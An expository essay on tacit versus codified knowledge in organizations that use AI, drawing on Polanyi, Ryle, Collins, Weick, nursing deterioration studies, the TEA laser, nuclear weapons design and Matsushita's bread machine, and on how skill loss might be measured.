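# Tacit Knowledge in Organizations That Rely on AI: Embodied and Codified Knowing, and the Evidence on Skill Loss

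## What are tacit knowledge and sensemaking?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in acting or judging but cannot fully put into words. An experienced nurse relies on it when she judges that a patient is getting worse even though his pulse, blood pressure and oxygen readings are normal. If a doctor asks why, she may say that he is paler than yesterday or keeps shifting in bed, or she may only be able to say that something is wrong.

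Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of this kind of worry. They identified 37 signs that trigger it and sorted them into ten groups. Most of the groups have ordinary clinical names, such as changed breathing, agitation or pain. One group, "knowing without a rationale", covers what nurses described as a gut feeling, a sixth sense, or something they could not put a finger on. These vague feelings appeared in interview studies and similar research but not in studies that analysed emergency calls nurses had made out of worry, presumably because nurses who have to give a reason for a call report the signs they can name.

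Interviews are weak evidence that the hunches are accurate, since people may best remember the ones that came true. Hospital records offer a firmer test. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* compared computer models that predict cardiac arrest or death twelve hours ahead, scoring them from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A model that used clinical data such as vital signs scored 0.16. A model that used only signs of nurses' concern, found in the pattern of what they chose to document, scored 0.19, and a model that used both scored 0.25. These scores are all low, but the nurses evidently noticed something that was not in the clinical data.

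The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge", which is usually summarized in his words from *The Tacit Dimension*, "we can know more than we can tell". His stock examples, which also appear in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), are everyday ones. People can pick out a face they know among a million others but usually cannot explain how. A cyclist can ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong idea of how she keeps her balance. Polanyi's explanation was that people rely on clues they are not attending to directly.

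Codified knowledge is knowledge that someone has recorded in words, rules, diagrams or data, so that others can use it without meeting its author. One example from hospital wards is the National Early Warning Score, which dates from 2012 and combines a patient's vital signs, oxygen needs and mental state into one number. A nurse can calculate the score from its written rules and call for help when the total is high.

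Tacit knowledge can become codified. Dutch researchers, for example, have turned nurses' worry into a scoring list. Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need*, reviewed the records of 4,581 patients at a Californian hospital for whom staff had called an emergency team. Eight observations that need no equipment, among them cold skin, laboured breathing and jaundice, separated the patients who died within a day from the rest better than the early warning score did. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, the eight observations reached 0.79 and the score about 0.70. However, these patients were already very ill. The hospital had also spent years training its staff in bedside assessment, so the same checklist might work less well for staff without that training.

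In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Ryle (1945) drew a related distinction between being able to do something (know-how) and knowing that some statement is true (know-that). He imagined a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every rule and maxim he can think of. The weak player can recite them all but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle concluded, partly from an infinite regress argument, that no amount of know-that adds up to know-how.

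Know-how and tacit knowledge overlap heavily but are not quite identical, although Hadjimichael and Tsoukas, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Tacit Knowledge in Organizations*, treat them as the same thing, as much of the management literature does. Ryle thought it always possible in principle to state the reasons why a skilled person succeeds, but he held that stating them is a different performance from succeeding.

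### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks people have used the term "tacit" without distinguishing three obstacles to putting knowledge into words. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he calls the resulting kinds of tacit knowledge relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is what somebody could tell but has not told. Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers of his book, that the knower may be keeping a secret or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. His early research followed scientists learning to build a new type of laser, and much of what they could get only from one another was relational. This knowledge fits the definition of "tacit" poorly because it can be put into words. Collins still calls it tacit because the learner's experience is the same. Until someone tells them, they can get the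 knowledge only by spending time with people who have it.

A hospital can contain a great deal of tacit knowledge, as a study of intensive care for newborns shows. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of the bowel and kills between 20 and 40 per cent of the infants who get it. Its early signs closely resemble common problems of an immature gut. Nursing textbooks often listed the signs without separating early from late, and nurses learned the difference from colleagues or from experience.

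Militello asked each nurse for a real case, drew up a timeline of it, and then went through what the nurse had noticed and suspected at each point. The answers yielded a usable guide. One or two early gut signs, such as a swelling belly, mean the nurse should watch for more. Two or more together with signs of infection mean the nurse should normally alert a doctor or the charge nurse. A discoloured or hard abdomen needs attention at once. The guide contains what the nurses had known for years, but one of its infection signs is simply the "look of the baby", which a new nurse still has to learn to recognise.

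Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle or judge by touch that a patient's skin is clammier than it should be. Collins holds that science could in principle describe such abilities completely. Polanyi gave a rule for balancing on a bicycle, which is that a rider who starts to tip must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. The rule does not help a learner, who has to practise riding. A document can therefore describe somatic knowledge, and an engineer might build something from the description, but reading it does not give anyone the skill.

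Collective tacit knowledge lies in a community's shared practice. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a discussion of Collins's views, reports that he describes the individual as a parasite who feeds on knowledge located in society. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on the people the baker works among. Hospital wards have similar standards, such as how worried a nurse must be before she wakes a senior doctor at three in the morning. These standards differ between hospitals and drift as staff come and go, and newcomers learn them by working there.

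Collins says that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He offers this as a judgement about the present state of knowledge and allows that some genius may explain the social realm tomorrow. He considers relational and somatic knowledge explicable in principle.

The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. When one of the reviewers offered the master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge, Collins objected that every craft contains all three. The nurse's hunch also combines them. Part of it is a pattern of early signs that an interviewer could get her to describe, part is the skill of her hands and eyes, and part is her sense of what this ward treats as serious. A good manual could explain the early signs, but the rest would remain tacit.

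### Sensemaking

A nurse who suspects that a patient is deteriorating still has to work out what is going on and get other people to act. Sensemaking is how people in an organization work out what is happening in an unclear situation, and so what to do. The term is most closely associated with the organizational scholar Karl Weick (1936–2026). *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes it as turning circumstances into a situation that people understand explicitly in words and can use as a starting point for action.

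Weick (2020), in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, describes sensemaking as a loop from flux to hunches, words, actions and back to flux. Flux is the stream of events before anyone has sorted it. On the ward, the nurse notices that a patient who chatted yesterday is quiet and grey today (a cue). She suspects an infection (a hunch) and tells a colleague (words). She takes extra readings and calls a doctor (actions). The doctor's treatment changes the patient's condition, and the nurse has a new situation to interpret. What people keep from one round shapes what they notice in the next. Tsoukas, Patriotta and colleagues (2020), in *On the way to Ithaka*, a commentary on Weick's main book, call this retention.

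Tacit knowledge is needed early in the sensemaking loop, because someone who has never learned what a sick patient looks like has no cue to start from. An experienced nurse can still struggle to put a hunch into words, and her colleagues can act together only on what she manages to say.

For Weick, a good account is a plausible one. People under pressure cannot wait for certainty, so they need a story good enough to act on, and that story may be wrong. Weick cites Scott Snook's study of how two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Snook argued that the pilots' mistake lay more in how they made sense of what they saw than in what they decided, and that he might have done the same in their place.

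Acting on an account does not always expose its errors, either. In Weick's example, doctors in an intensive care unit predict that a very premature infant will die, so they withdraw life support, and the death then seems to confirm the prediction. For this reason, Butcher's *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty* quotes the organizational scholar Sally Maitlis on the need to keep plausible accounts open to revision.

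### Three kinds of loss

The worry that AI erodes expertise covers three separate claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person or organization once had, though claims of deskilling are usually about individuals. To show it in individuals, a researcher has to test the same people without the AI aid, both before they start using it and after months or years of use. The researcher also needs a comparison group that kept working without the aid, because performance also changes with age, fatigue and the mix of cases.

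Failure to acquire occurs when a newcomer never learns a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. Before-and-after tests of veterans cannot detect this, because veterans learned the skill before the machine arrived. The right test compares newcomers who trained with the machine to newcomers at the same stage who trained without it, and neither group uses the machine during the test.

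The career stage at which nurses are tested matters a good deal. According to *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a review of research on how nurses recognise deterioration, novices rely mainly on physiological signs while senior nurses also use intuition. A first-year nurse who lacks intuition is therefore not unusual, with or without AI. Militello, however, found few differences between expert nurses and less experienced ones, all of whom had at least two years in nursing, and suggested that two years might be enough to learn the strategies she was studying. A test in the first month would find no skill in either group of newcomers, and a test given too late might miss a delay because the slower group had already caught up.

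Organizational loss occurs when something that no single member holds disappears. Weick thought of an organization as a pattern of linked actions that, as Tsoukas and colleagues put it, persists despite turnover among its people. The pattern can also disappear while everyone stays. Suppose that on one ward, a junior nurse will usually mention a vague worry, a senior nurse will go to look, and a doctor will come without asking for numbers. If staff begin to wait for a software alert instead, that chain may lapse even though each of them remains as perceptive as before.

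If a unit performs worse during software outages than it used to, but its members do as well as ever when tested individually, that would be evidence of organizational loss. Without the individual tests, researchers couldn't distinguish this loss from ordinary deskilling. Hadjimichael and Tsoukas report that the field disagrees about whether individuals or groups hold tacit knowledge, so some scholars would doubt that organizational loss is separate from individual loss.

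Measuring how well people perform with the aid switched on does not reveal any of the three losses. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested machine-learning software that estimates a patient's risk from nurses' charting patterns and displays it to the care team as a green, yellow or red icon. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to have the display or not. Over 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 35.6 per cent lower with the display.

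That is strong evidence that the display helped patients. It doesn't show whether the nurses who used it became better or worse at noticing deterioration themselves, because the trial measured outcomes such as deaths, length of stay and sepsis, which depend on both the nurses and the software. These outcomes can improve with a good aid even as the nurses contribute less to them, or worsen with a bad one even though the nurses' skill is intact.

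The question has some practical importance for this system because the software works from what nurses choose to record. If they came to rely on the icon and recorded fewer of their own concerns, its predictions could get worse too. Finding out would require turning the display off for nurses who had grown used to it and seeing what they still caught.

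## Why do practice theorists say that skilled knowing cannot be fully written down?

Many scholars of organizations doubt that nurses could write down everything they rely on to spot a deteriorating patient. If nurses could, a hospital could let the skill lapse at little risk, since later staff could relearn it from the instructions. These scholars hold the practice-based view, that knowing exists in skilled, bodily and social activity and cannot be separated from it. The rival representational view treats knowledge as contents that people can record, store and transfer. In *A time for monsters*, Faraj, Perez Torrents and colleagues (2025) describe these as the two dominant traditions in the study of organizational knowledge, and think that large language models (AI systems trained on vast amounts of text) unsettle both.

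The practice-based view rests on several philosophical arguments, which its supporters tend to cite together although they prove different things.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle argued against the idea that an act is intelligent because the person first considers a rule or truth and then acts on it. People can consider a rule well or badly, so on this view, considering it intelligently would require an earlier act of considering, which would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle compared this to a world where nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money.

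Hertzberg (2023) argues in *Acting Automatically* that someone following instructions that call for a screwdriver has to know what a screw is and how to use the tool, so applying the instructions is itself a skill. If every skill needed instructions, this one would need a second set explaining how to apply the first, and so on.

Ryle's supporters argue that know-how does not consist in knowing that a statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of their argument, which has three premises: doing something always draws on know-how, know-how consists in knowing that a statement is true (the premise they reject), and using such knowledge requires first contemplating the statement. But contemplating is also something people do, so it would draw on know-how too, which would require contemplating another statement, and so on without end.

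The philosopher Carl Ginet instead rejected the premise that people must contemplate what they know before acting on it. A person leaving a room knows that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, and she uses that knowledge without putting it into words, even silently. If Ginet is right, the regress shows only that people can act on knowledge without consulting it first. Some scholars think Ryle meant to show only that. Philosophers who believe that know-how is a kind of know-that have adopted Ginet's reply.

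Ryle also argued that knowing a rule is different from being able to apply it, and he illustrated this with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds a further statement, that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and recites it, but still sees no connection. More statements of the same sort do not help, because he lacks the ability to move from the premises to the conclusion. A hospital has the same problem if it responds to every misused protocol with another protocol about when to use it, because someone still has to recognize that a protocol fits a particular patient.

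Ryle still thought that people who can fish, cook or reason can extract principles from what they do, and that these principles, which he called "banisters for toddlers", help learners. He also thought that giving good advice takes separate abilities, so a person who knows how to behave may be bad at telling others how. The regress is therefore a reason for an organization to train people by practice and correction as well as by manual, but not a reason to think that the manual must leave something out.

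### Polanyi's two kinds of awareness

Polanyi based his argument on how attention works. He distinguished focal awareness of the thing a person is attending to from subsidiary awareness of the clues the person relies on to attend to it. Someone who gropes through the dark with a stick for the first time feels it jerk against his palm. With practice, he stops noticing the jerks and feels the tip of the stick touching objects. He still relies on the jerks, but he now attends from them to the objects.

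The two kinds of awareness interfere with each other. A pianist who concentrates on her fingers can find herself unable to play. Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives an example that is easy to try. If a person says the word "table" twenty times while attending to the movements of the lips and tongue, the word gradually loses its meaning.

Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002) later tested the claim about performance in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*. Footballers dribbled a ball through a line of cones while either listening for a particular word or keeping track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. Experienced players using their better foot were slower when they tracked the foot than when they listened for the word, while novices were faster. Experienced players using their weaker foot also did better when they tracked it. Attention to the details of a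 movement therefore seems to help while a skill is being learned and to disrupt it once practice has made it smooth.

Polanyi thought that performers cannot report some clues afterwards because those clues never reach consciousness. An example is the contractions of the eye muscles that help people judge distance. Other clues are in plain view, but people do not pick them out. He cited an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary in which people were briefly shown nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but they could not identify which syllables came before the shocks.

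An observer could identify them, however, by looking at the experimenters' list. Polanyi accepted that studies of workers' movements can identify some elements of a skill and may help in training, and that a person who analyses the elements and then recombines them may understand the whole better. But he insisted that such studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every element must still discover how to coordinate them. His argument about attention therefore implies a limit on what performers can notice while performing, but no obvious limit on what a colleague could record or what performers could reconstruct later, as the neonatal nurses did when Militello took them back through their cases.

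The medium of a record also affects what it conveys. Polanyi tells how investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of a suspected accomplice. Fuchs hesitated, and recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking about. Polanyi used the story to show how delicate recognition is, but it also shows that the film conveyed something the pictures had not.

Polanyi's second, more general argument is that explicit knowledge is useless until someone understands it, and understanding is tacit. A person who has never seen a car can memorize a driving manual, but he then has to match its pictures to the parts in front of him and practice the operations until he no longer has to focus on the text. Similarly, however clear an instructor is, the pupil must work out what the words refer to, and what he discovers is something the instructor could not tell him. Medical students, for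 example, need weeks of practice before they can make out the true shapes in a lung X-ray. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge.

This argument seems right, and it matters to any organization that plans to rely on its archives. A complete library of nursing manuals would be of limited use to people who had never sat with a sick patient. But the argument shows only that every document depends on what its reader already knows. Even a train timetable needs a reader who knows what a platform is, so the argument does not show that some part of nursing is harder to write down than the rest.

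### Bodily skill and the Dreyfus stages

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty placed much of this knowledge in the body. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), he discusses an organist who needs only an hour's practice to give a recital on an unfamiliar instrument, with its keyboards and stops in different places. The organist sits down, works the pedals, pulls out stops and gets a feel for the organ with his body. Merleau-Ponty thought an hour was too short to build a new reflex for every stop, and he did not believe the organist memorised a plan of the instrument.

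The organist example counts against the idea that a skill is a fixed set of movements, but less clearly against the idea that he has an internal model of organs in general and adjusts it to this one. He would not be aware of consulting a model, but people are unaware of most of what their brains do.

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and early critic of AI research, turned Merleau-Ponty's approach into an account of how people learn. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer and applied mathematician, proposed a five-stage model in a 1980 report for the US Air Force and revised it in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Learning to drive is one of their standard examples.

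| Stage | What the learner does | In a car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | Follows rules about features anyone can identify without experience | Changes gear at a speed the instructor has named |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses features learned from examples | Changes gear when the engine sounds strained |
| Competent | Faces too many features, so chooses a goal and attends to what bears on it | Works out whether the car is going too fast for a bend |
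| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then decides what to do | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Sees what matters and responds without deciding | Finds that the foot has already eased off the pedal |

The Dreyfuses held that learners gradually stop relying on rules as they advance. On this account, an expert who states her rules is returning to something like those she learned as a beginner, so a system built from them should perform competently at best. The nursing researcher Patricia Benner applied the model to hospital wards in *From Novice to Expert* (1984), and it has influenced nurse education ever since.

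The evidence for the model is thinner than its influence suggests, and most of it is people's descriptions of their own experience. The Dreyfuses reported one demonstration in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. That suggests he was not calculating variations consciously, but he was only one player, and the demonstration doesn't show what his brain was doing instead. Militello's finding that nurses with two years' experience differed little from experts also fits poorly with the model's long progression through five stages, at least for the task she studied.

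The Dreyfuses also acknowledged that experts stop and think when the stakes are high or a situation is strange. Much of the judgement that organizations care about involves this kind of deliberation, so the idea that experts act fluently without putting their reasoning into words fits a driver on a familiar road better than a team arguing over a diagnosis.

Hadjimichael, Ribeiro and Tsoukas (2024), in *How Does Embodiment Enable the Acquisition of Tacit Knowledge in Organizations?*, combine Polanyi with Merleau-Ponty to explain how people acquire tacit knowledge at work. More experienced colleagues direct a learner's attention to details of the task, and the learner scrutinises them to perform more smoothly. As the performance becomes fluent, the details recede into subsidiary awareness and the body begins to respond directly to what the task requires. This account fits the football experiment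 well, because conscious attention to the details helps early on and gets in the way later. On this account, spoken instruction also helps people acquire tacit knowledge.

Hadjimichael and colleagues infer tacit knowledge from fluent performance. Fluency is easy to observe, but a nurse can work quickly and smoothly and still be wrong about which patients are in danger. A study of skill loss therefore has to check nurses' judgements against what happened to their patients.

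### Knowing as something organizations do

In *Bridging Epistemologies*, Cook and Brown (1999) brought these ideas into management research by distinguishing knowledge from knowing. Knowledge is something people possess, even when they aren't using it, whereas knowing is part of action. A cyclist still has her knowledge of riding while she is asleep, but she is engaged in knowing only while she rides. Knowledge may be tacit or explicit, and it may belong to an individual or a group. Cook and Brown argued that each of the four resulting forms serves purposes the others cannot, and that people use them as tools in knowing. Explicit advice can help someone acquire a tacit skill, but the advice does not turn into the skill.

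One case was a group of workshops near Boston that made some of the world's best flutes. Several makers worked on each flute in turn. A maker who thought the previous person's work was not right handed it back, often saying little more than that it didn't feel right, and the two worked on it until both were satisfied. Each workshop's flutes kept a recognisable feel over decades, although no single maker was responsible for it and the workshops did not rely on written specifications to maintain it.

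In *Knowing in Practice*, Orlikowski (2002) studied a high-tech company that developed products across sites in many countries. She argued that its ability to do so consisted of everyday practices, including meeting face to face, learning by doing and maintaining a shared identity as employees of the company. In her view, the company's people produced this ability each time they acted, rather than drawing on a stored supply, and she called knowing "an ongoing social accomplishment".

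If Orlikowski is right, an organization can lose an ability simply because people stop doing the things that made it up. But one can describe almost any ability as something people do rather than something they have, and that doesn't prove the ability would vanish if they paused. A choir that takes August off, for example, can usually still sing in September. How long a practice survives without use is an empirical question that interviews in a working company cannot settle. Orlikowski also listed the practices in an article, so a manager elsewhere could read it and know what to try, though she would still have to get her own staff to do it.

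Hadjimichael and Tsoukas sort research on tacit knowledge in organizations by how it relates tacit to explicit knowledge. One group of scholars believes that people can convert each into the other, an idea associated with the Japanese theorist Ikujiro Nonaka. Another group, where the review places Collins as well as Cook and Brown, treats them as separate kinds of knowledge that people must combine to act. The practice group denies that anyone can separate them. It is by far the smallest group, with 19 of the roughly 177 works in the review.

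One of those 19 is a study by Tsoukas and Vladimirou (2001) of a call centre at a large Greek telecoms company, where operators had rules for handling queries. Even when two customers needed the same solution, an operator who read the same words to a frustrated caller as to a calm one would serve one of them badly. The operators adjusted the rules by drawing on shared practices they took for granted.

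Practice theorists argue that if the company wrote a rule for frustrated callers, somebody would still have to judge who counts as frustrated, which is Ryle's regress again. Drawing on Polanyi, they also argue that reflecting on what one took for granted is itself an activity that relies on further things one is not attending to. For this reason, Hadjimichael and Tsoukas say that people can articulate tacit knowledge only in part. Tsoukas, in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, therefore rejects the common assumption that tacit knowledge is waiting to be converted into explicit form.

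This argument shows only that no account can state everything its author relied on in giving it. A second account can state what the first took for granted, though it will take something else for granted in turn. Something is always left unstated, but the argument does not show that any particular piece of know-how must be. In practice, an organization has to find out case by case whether enough is left unstated to make people fail.

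### The TEA laser

The best-known case is Collins's study of the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory developed it in the late 1960s and announced it in 1970, and other laboratories began to copy it. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins visited laboratories in Britain and North America, asked scientists how they had built their lasers, and traced who had learned what from whom.

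He found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports as well as published papers. Nobody succeeded by learning from a go-between who had not built one. The successful groups had all had contact with people who had a working laser, usually through visits, telephone calls or moves of staff. Some groups had this contact and still failed.

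Part of the trouble was that the laboratories were competing, so scientists would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but not volunteer what he had failed to ask. In other cases the builders were unaware of what they knew. One electrical lead had to be short, which meant mounting a heavy component in an awkward position. People who copied the layout of a working laser kept the lead short without realising that it mattered. But someone working from a circuit diagram, which shows connections and not lengths, could easily put the component somewhere more convenient and end up with a laser that did not work. Collins later watched a physicist who had already built one laser struggle to get a second one working.

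Although the study is good evidence that the documents of the time were not enough, it only weakly supports the claim that no document could have been. Once somebody understood the problem with the lead, a single sentence would have explained it, so this was what Collins later called relational knowledge. But nobody could have written that sentence before discovering that the lead's length mattered, and an organization never knows how many similar instructions are missing from its manuals.

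*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), a later study by Collins, supports the same conclusion. Russian physicists had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, and Western groups took about twenty years to repeat the result. A group in Glasgow succeeded after working alongside one of the Russians. Collins attributed part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, but he also suggested that it would help if published reports briefly indicated how difficult the experiment is and how long it took to get right, which would make a reader less likely to give up after a week when success takes months.

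### Nuclear weapons design

The physicists Collins studied could visit a laboratory where someone had a working laser. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked what would happen if a practice stopped everywhere. They interviewed staff at the American weapons laboratories and compared the histories of national bomb programmes.

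Nuclear weapons designers relied heavily on computer programs, but those programs only approximated what happens in an explosion. A designer had to judge how far a new design could depart from designs that had already worked before the programs' predictions became unreliable. Newcomers learned this by working under experienced designers for years and seeing their own predictions succeed or fail in tests. The United States stopped testing in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who wanted to build them again would have the documents, but would have to do something closer to inventing than copying.

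The historical comparison gives this some support. Later programmes were generally not much faster than the first, as they should have been if a bomb were mainly a matter of information. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Fuchs by 1945 and exploded a close copy in 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, where the first bombs were designed, and still needed more than five years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test. However, these countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which takes years however much the designers know, so the dates cannot show how much of the delay was due to missing skill.

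In an experiment in the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They described the tests they wanted, and experienced staff sent back the results those tests would probably have given. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. The result counts against any claim that a first bomb requires an apprenticeship with people who have made one, although the physicists did get feedback from experts and never had to build the bomb.

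MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is stronger for the judgement needed to refine a design or vouch for an ageing weapon without testing it, neither of which the Livermore physicists were asked to do. The three years the physicists took also fit the idea of relearning, since they had to work out for themselves much of what designers at the same laboratory already knew.

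## Why do others say that knowing is representation and can be codified?

The Livermore physicists reached a credible bomb design with unclassified documents and some feedback, which is roughly what supporters of the representational view would expect. These supporters think that a skilled person knows things that are true and, separately, that someone with enough patience could identify those things and write them down. Philosophers have mostly defended the first claim, about what know-how is, while management theorists and economists have defended the second, about what organizations can record.

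### Know-how as knowledge of a fact

Philosophers call the first claim intellectualism. Its best-known modern defence is *Knowing How* (2001), by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who begin with grammar. If Ana knows where to buy bread, she knows the fact that she could buy it at a particular shop. "Ana knows how to ride a bicycle" has a similar form, so they argue that it also reports knowledge of a fact. On their account, Ana knows that a particular way of riding is a way for her to ride a bicycle.

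Ryle's regress, in which considering one fact always requires first considering another, was meant to show that know-how cannot consist of knowing facts. Stanley and Williamson answer that only intentional actions draw on know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses it, while a clumsy person who trips does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rest of the answer with a driver who brakes because she knows the light ahead is red. Even if that fact comes to mind, she does not call it to mind on purpose, so she needs no further know-how and the regress does not start.

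Ryle's supporters can drop the idea of considering a fact and say that merely using one takes know-how. Stanley replies that if using a fact is an action, so is using know-how, and Ryle's own view then also leads to a regress.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson has since revived the argument without relying on intentions. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot while reversing is acting intelligently, even though she didn't set out to remember. If bringing the right fact to bear can be intelligent, and every intelligent act draws on know-how, the regress starts again. Intellectualists can answer that her remembering is only evidence of know-how and isn't guided by it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age but aren't guided by it. This answer stops the regress but does not explain why some people reliably bring the right fact to bear, which Ryle's weak chess player could not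 do.

Another objection is that facts are easier to learn than skills. A swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and truthfully tells a beginner that she could swim that way too. The beginner now knows that this is a way for her to swim, but she may still drown if she jumps in.

Stanley and Williamson respond that the beginner knows the fact under the wrong mode of presentation, which is the way a person thinks of something. A man who sees in a mirror that somebody's coat is on fire may not realise that he is looking at himself. He has a true belief about himself, but he does nothing because he does not think of the person as "me". The beginner likewise thinks of the way to swim as what that person over there is doing. A swimmer thinks of it under a practical mode of presentation, which enables her to do it.

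Critics such as John Koethe suspect that this assumes the skill it is meant to explain. If grasping a fact practically just means being able to act on it, the theory has only renamed the difference between the swimmer and the beginner. Stanley later tried to do without practical modes of presentation. He suggested that the beginner learns only that she could swim that way after training, whereas know-how requires knowing that she can do so in her present physical state. But suppose a good swimmer forgets how to swim while her body stays just as capable. If she watches a film of herself swimming and is told that she can swim that way now, she knows the fact Stanley requires but still cannot stay afloat.

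Carlotta Pavese gives the most informative reply, comparing practical modes of presentation to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a particular machine can execute and specifies how to combine them. On her account, a person represents a task practically when they represent it as a combination of steps they can carry out. This explains a complex skill in terms of simpler ones rather than just relabelling it. The account still presupposes basic abilities, however, and critics of intellectualism doubt that the fine control of movement involves concepts at all. Some intellectualists, including Pavese, have accepted that point and added representations that do not consist of concepts.

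Even if intellectualism is true, it may therefore be of little help to a hospital that wants a manual. A sentence in a manual states a fact, but the reader may grasp it only as the beginner grasped the fact about swimming. Pavese's comparison suggests that written instructions work when they break a task into steps the reader can already perform. For example, "fold in the egg whites" is enough for a cook but nearly useless to someone who has never folded anything into a batter.

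### The bread-making machine

Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi turned codification into advice for managers in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). They argued that companies create knowledge by converting it between tacit and explicit forms. One of their examples, which Tsoukas quotes at length, is the Home Bakery, launched by the Japanese company Matsushita in 1987 as the first fully automatic bread machine for the home.

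An early prototype made bread that did not meet the design team's standards, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel to learn how to knead. At first her loaves were quite different from his, although both used the same ingredients, and neither could explain the difference in any systematic way. She learned by watching, copying and practising. Nonaka and Takeuchi call this socialization, in which one person acquires another's tacit knowledge by working alongside them.

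Tanaka could not write mechanical specifications, so she described the kneading movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch" and told them to make the propeller turn faster or more strongly. This is externalization, the conversion of tacit knowledge into explicit concepts. The engineers then joined her description with their knowledge of machines, which Nonaka and Takeuchi call combination. They added ribs inside the case, which stretched the dough by holding it back as the propeller turned. After a year of trial and error, the team had specifications that, by Nonaka and Takeuchi's account, reproduced the baker's technique and the quality of the bread Tanaka had learned to make.

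In the remaining conversion, internalization, people absorb explicit knowledge until it becomes tacit. For example, a new engineer might work from the specifications until she no longer needs to look at them. She could then pass on what she knows by working with somebody else, and the cycle would begin again.

However, Tanaka's words were not enough for the engineers, who also had to go to the hotel and knead dough. The division chief said, "If the craftsmen cannot explain their skills, then the engineers should become craftsmen." The phrase "twisting stretch" seems to have helped them largely because they had felt the dough themselves.

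Tsoukas objects that Nonaka and Takeuchi treat what Tanaka learned as a set of rules she had not yet stated. He thinks she learned a technique as well as much that could show only in how she made bread. He quotes the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who wrote that a pianist acquires artistry as well as technique, and that a scientist acquires the judgement to tell when his technique is leading him astray. In a later chapter, *Articulating Tacit Knowledge*, Tsoukas asks what "twisting stretch" did if it did not convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. His general view is that such talk draws people's attention to features of a practice that they had not noticed.

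That fits the engineers' visits to the hotel. However, the ribs stretch dough for people who have never heard of a twisting stretch, so at least one part of the baker's technique now exists in a form that works without him.

In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested the claim that the machine and its manual had captured the baker's knowledge by making bread with and without a machine and comparing the actions involved. They relied on a distinction Collins had drawn with the philosopher Martin Kusch between mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions. DevelopSense, a blog about software testing, explains that mimeomorphic actions are ones people want to perform the same way every time, such as a golf swing. Polimorphic actions, such as greeting someone, have to vary with the social situation, so someone who repeated the same movements each time would often get them wrong.

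A machine can replace a person in a mimeomorphic action by reproducing the movement. Collins and Ribeiro concluded that the bread machine did not contain the baker's skill, and that its users and the practices around it supplied what it lacked. Someone still has to choose a recipe, measure the ingredients and decide whether the loaf is fit to serve, and an industry supplies flour that behaves predictably.

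Nonaka and Takeuchi's supporters could fairly answer that Matsushita wanted a machine it could sell, and got one without needing everything the baker knew. The objection matters more to a company that hopes to do without its bakers, because a machine that kneads well will not diagnose why a new flour behaves oddly or predict what customers might like next year.

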